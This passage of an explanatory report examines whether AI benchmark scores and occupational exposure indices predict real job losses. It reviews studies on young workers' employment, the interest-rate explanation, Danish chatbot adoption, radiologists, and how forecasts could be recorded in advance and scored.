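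The evidence against using benchmarks to predict performance on real work is strongest for precise predictions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index would not have predicted the gap of 17 percentage points between them in Epoch AI's test of its own work.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents were better at some skills than others. They divided records of agents' work on the benchmarks into steps and calculated success rates for pieces of work with different numbers of steps. Agents did best at self-contained work, such as analysing information or producing a document. They had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others, even on simple tasks. Benchmarks contain few examples of coordination, so good results on the well-tested skills may not carry over to it. But the records came from different benchmarks,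 AI models and software, which may explain some of the gap between skills. The records also predate the newest models.

Wang and colleagues found few records with more than six steps outside computing, business and office work, so they could say little about how agents handle longer work in most job families. In software engineering, where they had many more examples, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew.

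Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how much AI improves on untested tasks with how often it succeeds at them. Progress on tested tasks can carry over fully while success rates remain unequal. Suppose AI's success rate on tested tasks rises from 60% to 90%, which multiplies the odds of success by six. If the odds on untested tasks also rise sixfold, a success rate that started at 10% reaches only 40%. A forecaster could correctly expect rapid improvement on the untested work without assuming that AI can already do most of it.

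Researchers could directly test whether benchmark scores transfer to real jobs by choosing occupations at random and asking people in them to set aside recent work, including some unusual cases. Before running an AI system on that work, they would publish predictions of its performance based on its existing benchmark scores. If the predictions were accurate for rare tasks as well as common ones, a few well-chosen benchmarks could replace thousands of separate tests. If the predictions were too high mainly for work that depends on colleagues or a firm's own records, adding programming tasks to the benchmarks wouldn't help, and researchers would need to test AI inside more workplaces.

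## Whether these measures have predicted employment

Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would forecast displacement badly if employers responded to AI in unexpected ways. The only way to find out whether such measures predict employment is to compare them with what later happened to jobs. For AI, the record covers only a few years, but economists have made similar forecasts about earlier changes.

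### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Massenkoff and McCrory describe a prominent 2009 attempt to measure which jobs firms could offshore, or move to workers in other countries. It identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but ten years later most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth. The measure may have been right that people abroad could do the work, but that didn't determine how many firms would move it, or when. Offshoring may still have had an effect, since the jobs might have grown faster without it.

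Massenkoff and McCrory also report that the US government's occupational forecasts have mostly been right about which jobs would grow, but have been little more accurate than a straight-line extension of past trends. Any new measure should therefore predict better than that extension does. Their own measure, observed exposure, has so far passed only a weaker check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034 for every 10 percentage points of additional exposure. The 2023 ratings alone had no such relationship with the projections. The check compares one forecast with another, and both could be wrong.

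Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, compared exposure scores with unemployment, using monthly records from every state's unemployment insurance office from 2010 to 2020. Their results therefore concern older kinds of AI. Earlier studies had mostly used employment and wages, which describe people who still have jobs.

Correctly forecasting that computers will take over much of an occupation may not be enough to predict what happens to that occupation. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk who did similarly routine work about 40 years ago. The last column shows the product of the changes in wages and employment.

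| Occupation | Change in wages | Change in employment | Change in total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | +39% | −32% | −5% |
| Inventory clerks | −13% | +175% | +139% |

Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic, leaving them with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so the number of jobs fell and pay rose. For inventory clerks, software took over the tracking and pricing calculations that had once required training, leaving them with counting and stocking shelves, which far more people could do. An index that added up the routine tasks in each job would have given both occupations a high score and would not have shown this difference.

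Autor and Thompson tested this explanation on 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They treated a task as expert if its description used specialised vocabulary. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% and its employment tended to fall. The explanation fits the clerks well, but only in hindsight, because a forecaster in 1980 would have had to predict which tasks computers would take over. Demand also affects employment, and the growth of online shopping probably accounts for part of the 175%.

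### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most widely discussed evidence about generative AI comes from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its monthly records for millions of workers at tens of thousands of firms. They divided occupations into fifths by AI exposure and followed employment in each age group through September 2025. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, with no comparable fall among experienced workers.

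The 16% figure controls for changes that affect a whole firm in a given month. If a software company cut a tenth of its workers exposed to AI and a tenth of its other workers, for example, the cuts wouldn't count as an effect of that exposure.

An August 2026 update by the same researchers, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, put the gap at 19%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16% because it compares employment growth without adjusting for firms. The unadjusted gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%, about half of which comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than from job losses.

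Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to employers hiring fewer young people, because workers weren't leaving these jobs much faster than before. They found the declines in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more to complement their own work.

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment had risen very slightly more in the most exposed group, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

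The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It would easily detect a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which doubled US unemployment, because the exposed group's rate would rise from 3% to 6%. But in an economy of 170 million jobs, one percentage point of a quarter of the workforce is more than 400,000 people, and a smaller rise could go unnoticed. The method would also miss an effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups.

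Among workers aged 22 to 25, the estimated rate of starting jobs in exposed occupations fell 14% compared with 2022, a drop that was barely statistically significant. Unemployment among young people stayed flat. Both findings can be right, because someone who can't get a job in an exposed occupation may take a different one, stay in their current job or go back to university.

More recent results are mixed. In July 2026, McCrory compared unemployment rates using newer data and got the same result, according to 新智元's *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026). But Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, though they weren't losing jobs any faster. Kaymak measured exposure by what AI can do, while Massenkoff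 and McCrory required evidence that people were already using it, so the two studies put different workers in the exposed group.

In *Aggregate or Structural?*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job-finding rates fell most for people from highly exposed occupations who had strong ties to the labour market. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important but not dominant factor.

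If AI were mainly keeping young people out of work, new graduates should be among the first affected. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied new graduates from June to August 2026, when many were looking for work. The graduates' unemployment rate didn't jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but didn't meet the official definition of unemployment made no significant difference.

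A real change in who gets hired can also leave the national unemployment rate steady, because the number of young people affected is small relative to the economy. The Dallas Fed reports that the most exposed occupations' share of employment among workers aged 20 to 24 fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group is about 9% of the labour force. If the whole 0.9-point decline had become unemployment, it would have raised the national rate by about 0.08 percentage points.

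### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether the employers who cut back on hiring were the ones using AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of AI use in Denmark to official records of individual workers' pay and hours. The late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, office clerks and software developers.

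The study mentioned earlier, which ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours, compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived. It found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, or among people who used chatbots every day. Eighty-five percent of users said they put the time they saved into other tasks at work.

Young people's employment had also fallen in exposed occupations in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at about the same rate as other firms. This is strong evidence that something other than firms' own use of chatbots caused the Danish decline up to December 2024. It is weaker evidence about the AI of 2026, which can carry out long tasks without supervision. The comparison could also miss an effect on firms that hadn't adopted AI, if they stopped recruiting because they expected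 to need fewer people later.

Hampole and colleagues studied US firms over a longer period, 2010 to 2023. They used online résumés to work out what each firm's AI specialists were building, then measured how closely the descriptions of those projects matched the O*NET tasks of the firm's other employees. If a firm used AI to forecast sales, its sales analysts would count as more exposed than its receptionists.

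Growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, which could hide job losses. To account for this, the researchers used firms' tendency to recruit from the same universities year after year. If a firm's usual universities happened to start producing many AI graduates, the firm could adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its own growth.

Their main result separates the effect of a job's average exposure from the effect of how unevenly that exposure is spread across its tasks. Suppose two jobs each have ten tasks and an average exposure of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the first, every task scores 0.2. In the second, two tasks score 1 and the other eight score 0, so the worker can spend the time AI saves on those eight. A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. A one-standard-deviation increase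 in the concentration of exposure in fewer tasks raised that share by about 7.5%.

The firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses. Differences in AI exposure accounted for about 14% of the variation in how occupations' employment shares changed, leaving most of it unexplained. The 14% comes from the same years used to estimate the effects, so it doesn't show how well the model would predict later years.

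Anthropic is an extreme case of AI adoption. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 its interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. This isn't by itself evidence of displacement, because the number of junior employees can still rise if a company is growing quickly. Output per person rose, but people's attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

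### The dispute over cause

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about eight months after the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates rapidly. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, and many firms respond by hiring less. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the decline in young people's employment, while other critics pointed to remote work, disruption from the pandemic and technology firms that had hired too many people.

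Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This chance is normally 20% to 80% lower in highly exposed groups than in less exposed ones, but the gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's launch. In the most exposed groups, the chance of claiming benefits levelled off after the launch instead of rising faster.

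In one statistical model that allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations more than others, exposure to AI after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 explained less than an additional 0.1% of the variation in unemployment risk. When the model left out this difference, the estimated effect of exposure after the launch looked large and highly significant. Researchers who only compare exposed jobs before and after the launch could therefore mistake the effect of interest rates for that of AI.

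Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied to the interest-rate argument in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They found that occupations more exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little exposure to AI. In their August update, they also found that the gap for young workers kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

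But they concede that when they adjust for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. In August they added that the gap shrinks when they account for education, is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys, and has become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

The two teams also measured different things. Insurance claims come from people who have lost a job, so a slowdown in hiring graduates would barely affect them. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and these gaps also opened before ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, graduates whose courses covered more material that language models can handle found their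 first jobs faster, which is evidence against the idea that AI made those skills worthless.

But the LinkedIn data on new jobs end in December 2024, and much of the gap in the payroll data appeared later. The evidence fits a decline that began for other reasons and that AI may have deepened from about 2024, though how much is still unknown.

Using a different exposure index doesn't resolve this. Frank and colleagues and Brynjolfsson and colleagues each tried several indices, and each team's results were similar across them. One of the indices Frank and colleagues used was based on records of Claude use. Other studies have conflicting results. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in exposed occupations, with little effect on unemployment, but it cites another study that linked rising exposure to higher unemployment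 and shorter hours.

Most of these indices give high scores to office work, which also tends to need more education and is easier to do from home. If something other than AI harms office workers, these indices will still appear to have predicted it. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 was related to whether an occupation allowed remote work. Comparing occupations that are equally suitable for remote work but differ in how much of their work AI can do would help more than creating another index.

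### Tested ability and rare work

None of these employment studies tested AI on the work itself. Frank and colleagues mainly used the 2023 ratings, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used both ratings and records of Claude use, and Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people whether they used chatbots, and Hampole and colleagues compared descriptions of AI projects with descriptions of tasks.

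Test results could help researchers date when AI reached a useful standard in each kind of work, which happened at different times. Frank and colleagues point out that AI had been improving for years before ChatGPT and has kept improving since, so no single date marks its arrival. If AI became good at drafting contracts in 2024 and at reconciling accounts in 2026, a researcher could check whether hiring of paralegals weakened about two years before hiring of bookkeepers. Interest rates, which also affect hiring, would be unlikely to produce the same sequence.

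Test scores would need adjusting for how much of the job the tests cover. In the tests by Mertens and colleagues, AI succeeded at 69% of the written questions about repair work and 64% of those about office support. If such questions covered 10% of repairers' working time and 80% of office workers', multiplying these shares by the success rates would give 7% of working time for repairers and 51% for office workers. The unadjusted scores would put repairers at greater risk than office workers.

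The studies also don't test whether rare tasks have slowed displacement. Hampole and colleagues' result on concentrated exposure comes closest, because it shows that employment in a job can fare better when AI affects only some of its tasks. But the unaffected tasks needn't be rare. If AI took over all of a clerk's data entry and none of the customer service, exposure would be very concentrated, even though both tasks came up every hour.

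Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people's employment fell in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks or written procedures. Experienced workers' employment rose in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and experience. The building firm's bookkeeper used tacit knowledge when she realised that the foreman could explain a short payment. However, tacit knowledge isn't the same as rare work. Calming an angry customer takes tacit knowledge and may happen every day, while the year-end close is rare but follows written rules.

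A direct test would compare occupations in which AI does equally well on common tasks but rare tasks take up different amounts of time. Let E be AI's success rate on an occupation's common tasks and T the share of working time that goes to rare ones. Researchers could estimate

change in employment = a + bE + cT + d(E × T).

If AI reduces employment, b is negative, and if rare work protects jobs from AI, d is positive. For example, suppose b is −0.2, d is +0.2 and the other two terms are zero. If E is 0.5, employment falls by 9% where rare tasks take 10% of the time and by 5% where they take half of it. The term cT is included because occupations with a lot of rare work might be growing or shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI.

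Bouquet and Sheffi's task shares could provide a first estimate of T for 290 occupations. Bouquet and Sheffi assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long, and they leave out unlisted work, so a result of zero for d wouldn't be conclusive. Random errors in T would tend to make any protective effect look smaller than it is.

### Radiologists

The best-known failed forecast about AI and jobs concerned radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would soon end the profession and said that people should stop training radiologists (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

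The forecast had some basis. Deena Mousa, a writer quoted in Inside Story, says radiology seems ideal for replacing people, with its digital images, pattern recognition and clear benchmarks. US regulators have since cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology, according to the trade publication Dark Daily. Some available tools can identify dozens of diseases or draft structured reports.

The number of active US radiologists nevertheless rose by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, who told Fortune (2026) that the country had a huge shortage of them. In 2025, their average salary was $571,000, and training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than in 2024.

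Radiologists may have kept their jobs because they do much more than read scans. Noahpinion describes a theory by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu in which radiologists stay employed because the person who reads the scans also has to do the other parts of the work. Hinton later said his prediction had been about image analysis alone, and he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

Demand for scans has also grown. Marit Health cites a study of 167 US radiology practices in which examinations rose by 31% between early 2018 and early 2024. If the number of radiologists grew at 10% a decade, it rose by about 6% in those six years, and each radiologist would have handled about 24% more examinations. This estimate is rough because it combines national employment with a sample of practices, and radiologists may have worked harder. But it shows that AI could have saved a good deal of labour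 per scan while the number of radiologists kept rising.

The supply of radiologists is limited as well. According to the law firm Reed Smith, training programmes haven't kept pace with demand from an ageing population and the growing use of imaging. Marit Health suggests that students were also scared away from the field, but their interest had fallen before Hinton's prediction. Between 1991 and the early 2000s, about 5–7% of final-year US medical students applied to radiology each year, but by 2015 only 3.8% did. Such a shortage would keep salaries high whether or not AI could do much of the work.

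Radiology is therefore a good reason not to forecast employment from one task, even a central one, but it is much weaker evidence that rare work protects jobs. To show that, researchers would need to know how much of radiologists' time goes to unusual cases and whether AI handles those worse than ordinary ones. Everyday parts of the job, such as talking to other doctors and taking responsibility for a diagnosis, could explain just as well why the job has survived.

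### What to record in advance

Massenkoff and McCrory set out their method before any large effect on employment had appeared, partly because it is easy to find a measure that fits after employment has changed. In a July 2026 essay, McCrory also put a 12-month limit on the judgement that AI still mostly helps workers rather than replacing them. 新智元 reports two signs that would count against that judgement: unemployment in exposed jobs starting to diverge from unemployment in other jobs, and human expertise starting to bring smaller returns when people work with AI agents.

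Some public forecasts are also partly testable. In May 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, as Humlum and Vestergaard note. Anyone will be able to check the unemployment forecast against the actual rate in 2030. The jobs forecast is harder to judge without a list of which jobs count as entry-level and the number that existed at the start.

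A fair test would set those details beforehand. The table gives an example for US bookkeeping clerks. All its numbers are invented except the official projection.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure of AI | Success rate on a random sample of bookkeeping work, weighted by working time, in December 2026 |
| Work the measure leaves out | 20% of working time |
| Outcome | Total hours worked by bookkeeping clerks |
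| Forecast | 12% fewer hours by December 2029, with a 90% chance of a fall between 4% and 20% |
| Rival forecast | 1.7% fewer hours, if they follow the official projection of 5.6% fewer jobs over ten years |
| Comparison group | Occupations with similar pay, education and scope for remote work, but lower AI success |

If hours then fell by 8%, the new forecast would be wrong by 4 percentage points and the rival by 6.3. Dividing 4 by 6.3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.37. The score is positive if the forecast that used the measure was more accurate than the rival, and negative if it was less accurate. One occupation could produce a good score by luck, so researchers should average the errors over many occupations before calculating the score. They should also check that about 90% of the outcomes fall inside the stated ranges.

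The forecasts should include a separate prediction about rare work. Researchers could choose two groups of occupations in which AI does equally well on common tasks, but one group has much more rare work. They could then state in advance how much less employment, measured in hours, should fall in the group with more rare work. If both groups lost the same share of hours, that would be evidence against the idea that rare tasks protect jobs.

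Researchers should count hours as well as people, because a count of jobs would show no change if ten building firms each cut their bookkeeper to four hours a week of unusual cases. They should also record hiring separately, because the clearest changes so far have been in who gets a first job. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* already publishes employment trends by experience and AI exposure using ADP's payroll data, so forecasters could check predictions about young workers every month without waiting for a new study.
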